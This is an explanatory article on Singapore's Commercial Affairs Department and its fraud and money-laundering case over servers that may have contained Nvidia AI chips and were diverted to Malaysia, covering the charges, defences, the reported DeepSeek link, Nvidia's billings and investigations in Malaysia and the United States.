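# Singapore's Commercial Affairs Department and the Nvidia server fraud case

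## What is the Commercial Affairs Department, and why do Nvidia servers matter?

The Commercial Affairs Department (CAD) is the part of the Singapore Police Force that investigates fraud, money laundering and other financial crime. Since February 2025 it has been looking into purchases of servers (data-centre computers) that may have contained Nvidia artificial intelligence chips. Singapore companies allegedly bought the servers by making false statements about who would use them, and the servers then went to Malaysia. AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) that five people and six companies faced charges by 13 November 2026. No verdict had been reported, and one of the five, Alan Wei, had pleaded not guilty, according to *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026).

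### Origins and structure

The government set up the department under the Ministry of Finance in 1984 to fight white-collar crime. The police already had some experience in the field, having created a Commercial Crime Division by the end of the 1970s. In 2000 the government restructured the CAD and moved it into the police force. Koh's *Safeguarding every day* (2020), the police force's own bicentennial history, attributes the change to the government's expectation that more sophisticated criminals would target the country's financial system. A further reorganisation in 2013 gave the department more resources and a larger role against money laundering and terrorism financing.

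The CAD is now Singapore's principal agency for investigating white-collar crime. The Singapore Police Force's *Commercial Affairs Department* page lists three groups within it. The Enforcement Group covers investment schemes, securities fraud, fraud against public bodies, and fraud by directors of private companies. The Financial Investigation Group handles money laundering, terrorism financing and scams. Its Financial Investigation Division III also investigates specialised frauds, including insurance fraud, maritime fraud and trade-finance fraud, which involves deceiving a lender that is funding a shipment of goods. The Intelligence and Admin Group includes the Suspicious Transaction Reporting Office, which receives and analyses reports of suspicious transactions and shares its findings with investigators in Singapore and abroad.

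The CAD became involved because someone allegedly lied to obtain the servers and others allegedly handled the proceeds. No division listed on that page is responsible for export controls.

Peggy Pao-Keerthi has been the CAD's director since 1 March 2026. She previously ran enforcement at the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator. Her predecessor, David Chew, had been director since June 2015. The server investigation began under him, and most of the charges came under her. Both are career government lawyers, and Chew left to become a chief prosecutor in the Attorney-General's Chambers, as the Singapore Police Force announced in *Change Of Command At Commercial Affairs Department* (2026). Investigators and prosecutors in Singapore work for separate bodies, but senior people move between them.

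### Powers, and who does what

CAD officers carry out their own raids. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Guardians of Our Home* (2022) emphasises this in a profile of one team leader, an accountancy graduate who investigates pyramid schemes and was "not deskbound, by any means". The police obtain bank records through production orders, which oblige a bank to hand over information. Under Chew, they moved these orders to an electronic system to get answers faster.

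Investigators can also stop assets from disappearing while a case is open. They may seize money or goods, or issue a prohibition of disposal order, which lets the owner keep an asset but not sell it or otherwise deal in it. The CAD's Anti-Scam Centre works directly with banks and can have accounts frozen quickly in scam cases. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) records that, in the server investigation, police issued a prohibition order on a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million in bank accounts.

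These measures are temporary and do not amount to a finding of guilt. The state needs a court order to take property permanently. Financial Investigation Division III examines a defendant's finances for concealed income, estimates how much of the defendant's wealth came from crime, and applies to the court to confiscate that share.

The CAD gathers the evidence, and the Attorney-General's Chambers decides whether to bring charges, which ones, and against whom. Financier Worldwide's *Financial crimes in Singapore* explains that the attorney-general alone has the power to prosecute under Singapore law. Journalists are using shorthand when they write that the police "charged" someone.

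In December 2002, the government announced that it would create Singapore Customs, a department combining revenue enforcement with trade documentation (Ministry of Finance, *Establishment of Singapore Customs*, 2002). Customs also administers Singapore's own export-control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act. One shipment can easily involve both a false entry on an export permit, which would therefore ordinarily be a matter for Customs, and a false promise to a private supplier, which is potentially fraud and goes to the CAD.

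The two agencies run joint operations with the immigration authority against travellers who carry undeclared cash across the border. There were 120 cases of missing or false declarations in 2023, according to the Commercial Affairs Department's *CAD Report 2023*. A bill that Parliament passed in August 2024 is more relevant to a case about goods. It allows Customs to share trade data with the Suspicious Transaction Reporting Office, to help investigators detect money laundering through trade. In such cases, the bank transfers may look normal until someone compares them with what the parties actually shipped.

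### Earlier cases

Agritrade International was a Singapore company that traded coal and palm oil. The CAD began investigating it in January 2020, and over the following months banks and finance companies that had lent it money filed police reports. Its former chief financial officer was convicted in December 2022 on 11 counts of cheating and one of falsifying accounts, and was sentenced to 20 years in prison the next month.

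The founder, Ng Say Pek, had left Singapore shortly before the investigation opened. China's Ministry of Public Security helped return him more than five years later, and he appeared in court on 2 December 2025 on ten counts of cheating. The Singapore Police Force's *Founder Of Agritrade International Pte Ltd Charged For Cheating* alleges that a digital lender called Funding Societies paid out S$8 million in ten transactions between August and November 2019 after seeing fictitious invoices. The S$8 million is the sum in Ng's charges alone, not the total losses of Agritrade's lenders. Chew called the affair one of Singapore's largest trade-finance fraud cases.

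The CAD also investigated the collapse of a much better-known company, the oil trader Hin Leong Trading. After a trial of more than 60 days, a court convicted its founder, Lim Oon Kuin, on two charges of cheating and one of instigating forgery, and sentenced him to 17 years and six months in prison. When the CAD published its 2023 report, he still faced another 127 charges.

The alleged method in the server case resembles trade-finance fraud, in which a lender releases money because it believes a document about a sale. The server suppliers allegedly released goods because they believed a statement about who would use them. The harm is harder to see in the server case, though. Agritrade's lenders wanted their money back, whereas the police accuse the server buyers of misleading suppliers about where the machines would end up, not of leaving the bills unpaid.

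The CAD's largest case is the money-laundering operation of August 2023. More than 400 police officers simultaneously raided addresses across the island and arrested ten foreign nationals. Police seized, or prohibited the disposal of, more than S$3 billion in assets. All ten people were later convicted and forfeited a total of about S$944 million, and a court ordered the surrender of about S$1.85 billion more linked to 15 other foreigners. The state thus recovered roughly S$2.8 billion, most of what the police had frozen. The CAD says reports of suspicious transactions from industry helped start that case. The server investigation began with an anonymous tip-off.

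The police chose to publicise these cases, so they are poor evidence of how often CAD investigations come to nothing, but they are better evidence of how long cases take. The first conviction in the Agritrade case came nearly three years after the investigation opened, and the founder was not in court until almost six years after it opened. By that standard, it is unremarkable that the server case has no verdict after 21 months.

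### AI servers and the US chip rules

An AI server is a data-centre computer built around graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at the same time. Training and running an AI model both consist mostly of such calculations. A typical server holds eight GPUs, and developers link thousands of servers to train the largest models. Nvidia, a US company, designs the GPUs that most developers want.

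Manufacturers build Nvidia's chips into servers and sell the complete machines, either to the people who will run them or to intermediaries, so Nvidia often doesn't deal with the final customer. A chip may pass through several owners before the server containing it reaches its user. The suppliers in the Singapore charges are three such manufacturers: the American companies Dell and Super Micro Computer, and the Taiwanese company Asus.

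In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule also covered computers containing those chips, since otherwise a buyer could import the chips inside a server. The bureau argued mainly that China could use advanced computing to design weapons and improve military planning, but it also cited the use of AI in surveillance. A year later it tightened the limits, after Nvidia had designed slower chips for the Chinese market that fell just below the original threshold. The US government has changed the rules several times since, sometimes loosening them.

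The United States imposed these export controls unilaterally, without the agreement of an international body. A chip covered by the rules stays covered after it leaves the United States, so a company in a third country needs a US licence to send it on to China, just as an American exporter would, but the United States has no police force in that country to enforce the requirement.

### End-users and diversion

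Whether a sale needs a licence depends on where the goods are going and who will use them. A supplier cannot observe either at the time of sale, so it requires the buyer to name the end-user, the person or company that will operate the machines, and often to promise that the goods will go no further. The buyer's answer also protects the supplier, which risks penalties if it ships despite obvious warning signs.

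The first Singapore charges concerned assurances about who would use the servers and whether they would be passed on. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Singapore Charges Three After Probe Into Nvidia Server Fraud* (2025), the dispute is over whether the accused misled a server supplier, including about the real end-user. The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, described an alleged promise that the items would go only to the "authorised consignee", the recipient named in the deal.

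Diversion means sending controlled goods to a place or user other than the one declared. Suppose a company in China wants a hundred servers that no supplier may sell to it without a licence. A company in Singapore orders them from an American manufacturer and names itself as the end-user. During the period of the alleged offences, from late 2023 to early 2025, AI chip sales to Singapore companies generally did not need the licence required for sales to China, so the manufacturer ships the servers. The Singapore company exports them to a firm in a second country, and that firm sends them to China. Each invoice on its own looks like ordinary trade. Only the last shipment goes to a restricted buyer, and by then the manufacturer may be two or three transactions removed from the sale.

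Part of this pattern resembles what investigators have described. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports preliminary findings that servers from Dell and Super Micro, possibly containing Nvidia chips, went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. Those findings do not include the final leg in the example, to China.

Trade statistics are of limited help in detecting diversion because the country on the invoice is often not the country of delivery. Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament in February 2025 that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue. The rest of what Nvidia billed to businesses in Singapore involved no shipment into the country, AsiaOne reported. This is not improper, since multinational companies routinely buy through one office for use in another. A large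 Nvidia sales figure for Singapore is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, and a small volume of deliveries cannot rule it out.

A Chinese company also did not need to import a server to use it. Until recently, Chinese firms could get access to advanced chips through data centres and cloud-computing arrangements outside China, according to The Business Times' *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). A Chinese customer could therefore have used a server in Malaysia over the internet, so the server's presence there does not in itself prove that anyone broke the US rules. The CAD has been investigating the separate question of whether the buyer told the supplier the truth about who would use the server.

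## What do the charges allege, and where do the court cases stand?

The case followed an anonymous tip-off about servers sent from Singapore to Malaysia and perhaps on to an unknown destination. K. Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, said on 3 March 2025 that the tip-off had not come from any country, AsiaOne reported. The United States had seemed a plausible source because American lawmakers had singled out Singapore over chip shipments to China in a letter that January.

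### The raids and the first charges

On 26 February 2025 the police and Singapore Customs jointly raided 22 locations, arrested nine people, and took away documents and electronic records. By then the police were investigating 22 people and companies, whom they did not name, for suspected fraud by false representation, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Customs was separately investigating possible offences under the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act.

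Prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie held senior posts in the Aperia Group, a Singapore technology business, and allegedly conspired to defraud a server supplier. Li Ming, a Chinese national who allegedly controlled another company, Luxuriate Your Life, faced a separate fraud charge.

On 6 March, prosecutors named Dell as the supplier in the charge against Wei and Woon and added a second fraud charge against each man, alleging that the two had assured Super Micro that only the authorised recipient would get the goods. They also brought an additional charge against Li under the Computer Misuse Act, alleging that he used a company bank account without authority to move money for Luxuriate Your Life.

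Details of the investigation emerged at the same hearing, as Chua (2025) reported in *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*. CAD officers had seized 42 phones and computers. They were asking banks for statements to trace money linked to Wei and Woon, and they wanted help from police in other countries. The prosecution asked to hold all three men for another eight days. Li's lawyer objected that the bank records and foreign inquiries had nothing to do with Li, and that nobody had called Li a flight risk. The prosecutor replied that Li might collude with others or contaminate the evidence, and the judge sided with the prosecution.

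On 13 March the court offered bail of S$1 million to Li, S$800,000 to Wei and S$600,000 to Woon. The prosecution told the court that the total amount involved was believed to be about US$250 million (S$334 million) for Wei and Woon, and US$140 million for Li (Devaraj, 2025, *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*). These amounts were presumably the value of the server purchases, not anyone's profit. Both were early estimates, given while investigators were still working out the scale of the alleged offences and before prosecutors had brought most of the present charges.

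The court adjourned all three cases to 2 May 2025. The next new charges came nearly 13 months after those of 6 March 2025.

### The charges of 2026

On 2 April 2026 prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of Aperia International, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to mislead Dell. The Star's *One more individual with AI chip fraud charged* (2026) places the alleged conspiracy in 2024. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) gives a longer period, from November 2023 to February 2025, the month of the raids.

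Prosecutors brought further charges against Lim, Woon and Li on 1 July and against Wei on 6 July, adding a third supplier, Asus, to the case. They also charged companies for the first time. The police reasoned that the Aperia companies must answer for what Wei, Lim and Woon told suppliers as their key officers. Each of the three officers now faces eight fraud charges, and the three Aperia companies face eight between them.

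A fifth individual, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, were charged in November, almost certainly on the 13th. The Singapore Police Force published *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026) that day, and AsiaOne also reports that Shi was charged on Friday the 13th. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026), an early version of a developing story, gives the date as 12 November.

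The table below combines the Singapore Police Force's account of the July charges with two press reports. *Man charged with fraud allegedly used over $38m* (Alkhatib, 2026) gives the number of charges against Wei and each Aperia company, and EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) gives the figures for Superphi and NJ Global. Job titles vary a little between sources. Chua described Woon in 2025 as chief operating officer of Aperia Cloud Services, while the police call him head of sales at Aperia International.

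| Defendant | Role at the time | Charges | Maximum penalty per charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia Group | 8 fraud, 3 money laundering | Fraud: 20 years in prison, a fine, or both. Money laundering: 10 years, a S$500,000 fine, or both |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia Group | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering | Same as Wei |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering | Same as Wei |
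| Li Ming | Alleged controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 fraud | 20 years, a fine, or both |
| | | 1 fraudulent trading | 7 years, a S$15,000 fine, or both |
| | | 1 abetting unauthorised access to a bank account | 2 years, a S$5,000 fine, or both |
| | | 1 abetting a director's failure to exercise reasonable diligence | 12 months or a S$5,000 fine |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director, Superphi; chief operating officer, NJ Global Financial | 41 money laundering | 10 years, a S$500,000 fine, or both |
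| Aperia International | Server buyer | 5 fraud | A fine |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Aperia Group company | 2 fraud | A fine |
| A-Speed Infotech | Aperia Group company | 1 fraud | A fine |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Intended server buyer | 2 fraud | A fine |
| Superphi | Bought servers from Aperia International | 6 money laundering | S$1 million or twice the alleged benefit, whichever is greater |
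| NJ Global Financial | Bought servers from Aperia International | 35 money laundering | Same as Superphi |

That makes 75 charges against individuals and 51 against companies. The number of charges a defendant faces is a poor guide to how severe the punishment could be. Shi has by far the most charges because prosecutors brought one for each transaction, but each carries half the maximum prison term of a fraud charge.

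### One alleged purchase, step by step

In the alleged dealings with Dell, Aperia International approached Dell's Singapore branch for servers, and Dell supplied them after being told that Aperia International would be the end-user. The police allege that Aperia International was never going to be the end-user, and that Wei, Woon and Lim had agreed to mislead Dell about this.

The charge falls under section 424B of the Penal Code, and the police describe the offence as dishonestly making a false representation. On that description, prosecutors have to show that someone made the statement to Dell, that it was false, and that the person who made it was dishonest. Because the charge is conspiracy, prosecutors also have to show that the three accused agreed on the plan, so it should matter less which of them wrote to Dell.

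The prosecution may find falsity the easier part to prove. Aperia International allegedly passed 917 servers to Superphi and NJ Global between May 2024 and February 2025, and a company that sells a server on is not, in the ordinary sense, its end-user. But nobody has publicly matched those 917 servers to particular orders from Dell, Super Micro or Asus, so the prosecution still has to connect each statement to the servers it concerned.

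Dishonesty looks harder to prove, because a statement about who will use a server is partly about the buyer's plans, which can change. Suppose Aperia International ordered servers for its own data centre, lost the customer it had in mind, and sold the machines six months later. It would have given Dell wrong information, but not necessarily lied. If it had already agreed to sell the servers to another company before it placed the order, that would be much stronger evidence of dishonesty. The order of events is likely to matter a lot, which may be why investigators wanted the phones, computers and bank statements.

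The meaning of "end-user" is also open to argument. A cloud-computing company owns servers that its customers operate remotely, and it could sincerely regard itself as the user. The exact wording matters in the allegations against Li. In March 2025 his alleged falsehood was that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end-user of goods from Super Micro. By July 2026 the police were alleging more specifically that Li told Super Micro, on two occasions in November 2023, that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others, and that he was one of its employees. If Li said this, Super Micro would have known that other companies were going to use the machines. The alleged lie must then be that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them out at all, along with the claim about Li's job.

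As the police describe the offence, the prosecution does not need to prove that a server contained an Nvidia chip, that it reached China, or that anyone broke American law. Those facts could still help explain why someone would lie to a supplier. A buyer with nothing to hide about the real user would have little obvious reason to name a false one.

The parties allegedly deceived were private companies. Shanmugam described the offence more broadly in March 2025, when he said that false representations within Singapore about the servers' final destination would be an offence under Singapore law. That would also cover lying to a government agency, for instance on an export permit. A company could lie to Dell about the end-user but truthfully tell Customs that it was shipping the servers to Malaysia. Customs was investigating possible import and export offences in February 2025, but none of the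 charges that the police have described since then falls under the laws covered by that investigation.

### Where the money allegedly went

Prosecutors have charged Wei, Woon and Lim with both fraud and money laundering. The fraud charges concern what suppliers were told, and the laundering charges concern what the accused did with the proceeds, which Singapore law calls the benefits of criminal conduct.

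Wei allegedly used the largest sum, about S$38 million in criminal benefits, to buy a house between July and October 2024. The police value the house at about S$55 million, so they treat roughly 70 per cent of its value as tainted, but their order against disposing of it covers the whole house. The offence here is "converting" criminal benefits, which in this case means using them to buy property.

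The other laundering charges against the Aperia officers concern money received in personal bank accounts. The police allege that Wei acquired about S$5.8 million, of which about S$3.2 million came from crime. They allege that Lim and Woon each acquired about S$1.2 million, of which about S$1 million came from crime.

At the bail hearing in March 2025, the prosecution told the court that Wei was believed to have received a dividend of at least S$10 million, and Woon a bonus of at least S$1 million, from a company involved in the case. These amounts are consistent with the price of the house and the money in Woon's account, but the police have not said that either came from these payments. If they did, much of this money left the business openly, as a dividend and a bonus. The laundering charges would then depend heavily on the fraud charges, because a dividend from honest trading is not a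 benefit of crime.

The charges against Shi involve goods rather than cash: the 917 servers, allegedly sold in 41 transactions. The prosecution alleges that Aperia International obtained the servers by fraud, which made them criminal benefits. On this theory, a company laundered the servers if it bought them with reasonable grounds to believe they were criminal benefits. Shi allegedly consented to the purchases as a key officer of both companies.

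Shi's 41 charges are for money laundering, and none is for lying to Dell, Super Micro or Asus. The alleged fraud was by Aperia International. Some reports are unclear about this. AsiaOne wrote that Shi faced charges for consenting to fraud by false representation, although the same article correctly describes the charges elsewhere as money laundering. The headline of CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) could give the same impression, but its summary refers to money laundering.

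The case will therefore depend largely on what Shi's companies had reason to believe. The phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" suggests that prosecutors need not prove the companies knew about the alleged fraud. Prosecutors could point to warning signs that a sensible buyer would have noticed, such as an unusual price or a seller that had promised to keep the goods. No such details are public. Buying servers from a company that owns them is ordinary trade, and a buyer has no obvious reason to know what the seller once told the manufacturer.

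Boult (2026), in *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case*, a news item published by an identity-checking company, puts the purchases at more than US$100 million. That is over US$109,000 per server. If a court took the purchase price as the value of the criminal benefit, the maximum fines, at twice that value, would total more than US$200 million across the 41 charges against Superphi and NJ Global. Courts do not usually impose the maximum on every charge.

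### The defence

Wei and the three Aperia companies say they will contest every charge. In a statement on 6 July 2026, quoted by Alkhatib, their lawyers at WongPartnership said the transactions were commercial dealings with suppliers and customers in the United States and elsewhere, and had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions. They added that their clients were cooperating with the authorities so that "regulatory flux" would be taken into account.

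The lawyers did not explain what they meant by "flux", but the United States tightened its chip rules in October 2023, a month before the first alleged false statement, and kept changing them. A company trading in servers at the time could have been honestly confused about which sales needed a licence, how to answer a supplier's form, or whether a cloud provider counted as an end-user. Such confusion would be evidence against dishonesty.

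Uncertainty about export licences is a weaker answer to the central allegation, because a change in American rules does not change who will use a server. If the prosecution can show that Wei, Woon and Lim knew another company would take the machines when they named an Aperia company, that uncertainty will not explain the statement, though it might still affect the sentence. The defence will have a much stronger argument if the prosecution can show only that Aperia International later resold the servers. The lawyers' reference to "customers" fits either account, since cloud providers and resellers both have customers.

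The objection Li's lawyer made in March 2025 concerned custody, not guilt. A week later, the lawyer accepted the S$1 million bail but reserved the right to revisit it.

### Pleas and hearing dates

Wei opposes the charges, but it is not clear that he or anyone else has formally entered a plea. None of the four people then charged had done so by 1 July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). Hess reported on 7 July that Wei had pleaded not guilty. Alkhatib's account of the 6 July hearing mentions only the lawyers' statement that Wei would contest the charges, and Hess may have been paraphrasing that statement.

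The four were due on 3 July at a pre-trial conference, where the court and lawyers prepare a case for trial. Wei and the Aperia companies had another on 14 August. Boult reported that the cases against Wei, Woon, Lim and Li were still pending on 13 November. No trial date has been confirmed for any defendant. EconoTimes, citing CNA and The Straits Times, reported that Shi, Superphi and NJ Global are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

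## Where did the servers go, and is there a link to DeepSeek?

Singapore's police know that the servers went to Malaysia but have not said whether the machines stayed there. No government has published evidence that any of them reached DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that news reports tied to the case at the time of the first charges. Much of the American interest in the case is about where the servers ended up, though the fraud charges do not depend on it.

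### The route to Malaysia

K. Shanmugam said at a press conference five days after the raids that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), he did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination. He thought there was some basis for assuming that the servers had gone further, but would not speculate. He also had no figure for the number of servers.

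He was less sure what was inside them. "We assessed that the servers may contain Nvidia chips," he said, adding that he could put it no higher than that. He was equally careful about whether they held anything subject to US export controls. The public wording has hardly changed since. *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (Hsiao, July 2026) still describes servers that "may have contained" Nvidia chips. An order form would normally show which chips a server holds, so by then investigators probably knew more than they were saying in public, and the fraud charges gave them little reason to say more.

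The servers' route matters more to the other offence Shanmugam raised, deceiving Singapore's agencies. He said companies might have given the wrong ultimate destination on customs-related documents. That is harder to prove from Singapore than a lie to Dell about the end-user, because investigators have to find out where the servers actually went. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he told reporters. He had asked the United States and Malaysia for information.

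### How DeepSeek came into the case

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, surprised some prominent engineers by how close it came to American systems. Data Center Dynamics reported in *US investigates if DeepSeek got Nvidia GPUs from Singaporean companies* that the company said it had used Nvidia H800 chips, which were slower than those American companies could buy, and had spent only US$5.6 million training the underlying model. Rivals wondered whether DeepSeek had left something out.

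At the end of that month, Bloomberg Law's *US Probing If DeepSeek Got Nvidia Chips From Firms in Singapore* (2025) cited unnamed people familiar with the inquiry, who said US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through third parties in Singapore. The Diplomat's *Is China's DeepSeek Using Smuggled AI Chips From Singapore?* (2025) cited a Reuters report, based on a single source, that the Commerce Department was looking into DeepSeek's chips. The Bloomberg and Reuters reports came four weeks before Singapore's raids and described only an inquiry in progress.

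The link between the criminal case and DeepSeek came from the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia (CNA), which wrote that it "understands the cases are linked to the alleged movement of Nvidia chips" for DeepSeek's use. The news agency AFP quoted this in *Singapore charges three for fraud reportedly linked to Nvidia chips*, carried by The Guardian Nigeria. Journalists generally write "understands" when they have information from someone they will not name. Reuters also repeated the link, attributing it to domestic media, in *Singapore charges 3 with fraud linked to movement of Nvidia chips* (2025), carried by Free Malaysia Today. Neither article independently confirms the link, since both agencies were passing on what local outlets had reported.

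Shanmugam's replies did not settle the matter. He opened the press conference by mentioning speculation that the case was linked to the circumvention of US chip controls, and called the case "unrelated". Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with his statement shortly afterwards that the servers might contain controlled items. He seems to have meant that Singapore was not acting as part of an American investigation, because he immediately called its own investigation independent. When a Bloomberg reporter asked whether any chips had gone to China, and to DeepSeek in particular, he said he would be happy to share that information at an appropriate time if the authorities had it.

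Nothing published since has confirmed the link. The police have not named DeepSeek in describing any of the charges, and neither Singapore nor the United States mentioned the company in their November 2026 statements on a related investigation. The last servers that Shi Bingzhe's companies allegedly bought arrived too late to train R1. Earlier ones could have been used to train it, but so could many other servers.

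In December 2025, The Information reported more specifically that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation to develop its next model. Its unnamed sources said the chips were installed in data centres in unspecified countries where Nvidia could sell them, passed inspection, and were then sent to China in pieces, according to Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Nvidia was only beginning to ship Blackwell chips in volume when the alleged Singapore purchases ended, so this hardware was probably mostly different from the servers in that case. If the account is right, DeepSeek is more likely to have used other smuggled chips too, and passing an inspection does not prove that a server stayed where it was inspected.

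The case may be linked to China even if no servers were smuggled there. In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal connected Li Ming, one of the defendants, with a network that allegedly supplied computing capacity to Chinese customers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026). The servers could have stayed in Southeast Asia. None of Li's charges in Singapore alleges that he supplied Chinese customers.

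### Nvidia's Singapore billings

Nvidia's *Segment Information* for the quarter to 27 October 2024 attributed US$7.7 billion of the company's US$35.1 billion revenue to Singapore, based on customers' billing addresses. The company noted that most of the shipments went elsewhere. The figures had made Singapore look suspicious because its share of revenue had risen from 15 to 22 per cent in a year, and its total exceeded the US$5.4 billion attributed to China and Hong Kong together.

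Nvidia said that many of these customers were buying for products destined for the United States and other Western countries, as the Ministry of Trade and Industry noted in its *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025). Tan See Leng reported that the goods that reached Singapore made up "less than 1 per cent" of revenue. These went mainly to major enterprises and the government, according to the ministry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025).

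Nvidia later began sorting its revenue by the location of each customer's headquarters, which allows a rough check on this explanation. *Segment Information* in its accounts for the year to January 2026 restates the previous year's revenue on this basis, with only US$4.4 billion coming from customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China. Under the old method, Singapore alone had accounted for US$17.4 billion in the first nine months of that previous year. At least US$13 billion of that, about three-quarters, must therefore have come from companies based in the United States, Taiwan or China.

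So the billing explanation is broadly right, but the customers were not necessarily all Western. Companies based in China accounted for US$25 billion for the full year, but Nvidia had billed only US$11.6 billion to addresses in China and Hong Kong in the first nine months. Unless that total more than doubled in the last quarter, Chinese companies were receiving a good share of their invoices elsewhere, and Singapore is an obvious candidate. This is not evidence of smuggling, because Nvidia could still lawfully sell Chinese companies gaming hardware and its less powerful AI chips.

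The alleged fraud is also far too small to explain the 22 per cent. Prosecutors' early estimates for the first three defendants came to US$390 million, about 5 per cent of one quarter's Singapore billings, and the alleged purchases were spread over more than a year. Wccftech reported that Singapore's share was again 22 per cent in the second quarter of Nvidia's 2026 financial year, several months after the raids.

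The "less than 1 per cent" figure proves just as little. One per cent of US$35.1 billion is US$351 million, so nearly the whole alleged scheme could fall within that limit in one quarter. Nvidia's figures might not include these servers at all, because when Dell sells a finished server to a company in Singapore, the revenue is Dell's. The ministers also did not explain whether their figure counted goods that only passed through Singapore on the way to Malaysia.

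### What Malaysia found

Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) opened an inquiry on the day of Shanmugam's press conference, according to the national news agency, Bernama (*MITI Investigating Allegation Nvidia's AI Chips Moved To Malaysia From Singapore*, 2025). Three days later the minister, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, told the upper house of parliament that there were no findings or reports that Nvidia chips had moved from Singapore to Malaysia (Bernama, *No Finding, Report On Malaysia's Link In Nvidia Chip Fraud Case*). His statement may not have contradicted Singapore's, because he was talking about chips, whose presence Singapore had not confirmed either, and the inquiry was only three days old.

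Malaysia's investigation was still open on 25 March, with the police, Customs and the communications regulator taking part (The Edge Malaysia, *Nvidia AI chip fraud case under probe*). Malaysia has not announced a result since. On 14 November 2026, the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, said police had been investigating since April 2025 under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, the country's export-control law, to find out whether smugglers were using Malaysia as a transit hub and whether local proxy companies were involved. The central bank and the tax authority had joined the investigation. Saifuddin called it very complex and said police had kept the trade ministry (MITI) informed, but did not say what they had found (The Straits Times, *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025*, 2026).

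From 14 July 2025, Malaysia required a permit to export, tranship or move in transit any high-performance AI chip of US origin. MITI's announcement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), based the requirement on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, which covers goods that are not on Malaysia's control list. Under that section, exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse the goods or put them to a restricted use.

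The legal basis looks narrower than the announcement. MITI said all such shipments needed a permit, but it also described section 12 as applying only when the exporter has some reason for suspicion. The ministry presented the measure as a way to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the control list.

The permit requirement covers chips leaving Malaysia, but companies still don't need a permit to bring them in. It came about five months after the last alleged sale in the Singapore case. The Act is older than the requirement, so it may still apply to earlier shipments.

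Servers that stayed in Malaysia could still have had Chinese users. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end-users, and people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, as Teoh reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026).

### Two investigations of Megaspeed

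The most detailed public account of police trying to trace servers beyond Malaysia concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore-incorporated cloud computing company that reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. In February 2025, the police and Customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. The servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations.

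The US Commerce Department had opened its own investigation earlier, in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list the next month. This chronology comes from the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), issued on 16 November.

Singapore says it learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June 2025, when officers from the US Bureau of Industry and Security visited the company for a post-shipment verification. These visits check that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. By that account, both governments had been investigating the same company for about four months without Singapore knowing. Shanmugam publicly asked for American help during that period.

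The two governments agree that the visit took place and that Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, was there, but they describe it differently. The US departments called it an enforcement action conducted with Singaporean officers, and said the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore's ministry called it a voluntary check by the Americans, and said its police interviewed Huang the same day for their own case. Neither government has disclosed whether the officers found the servers.

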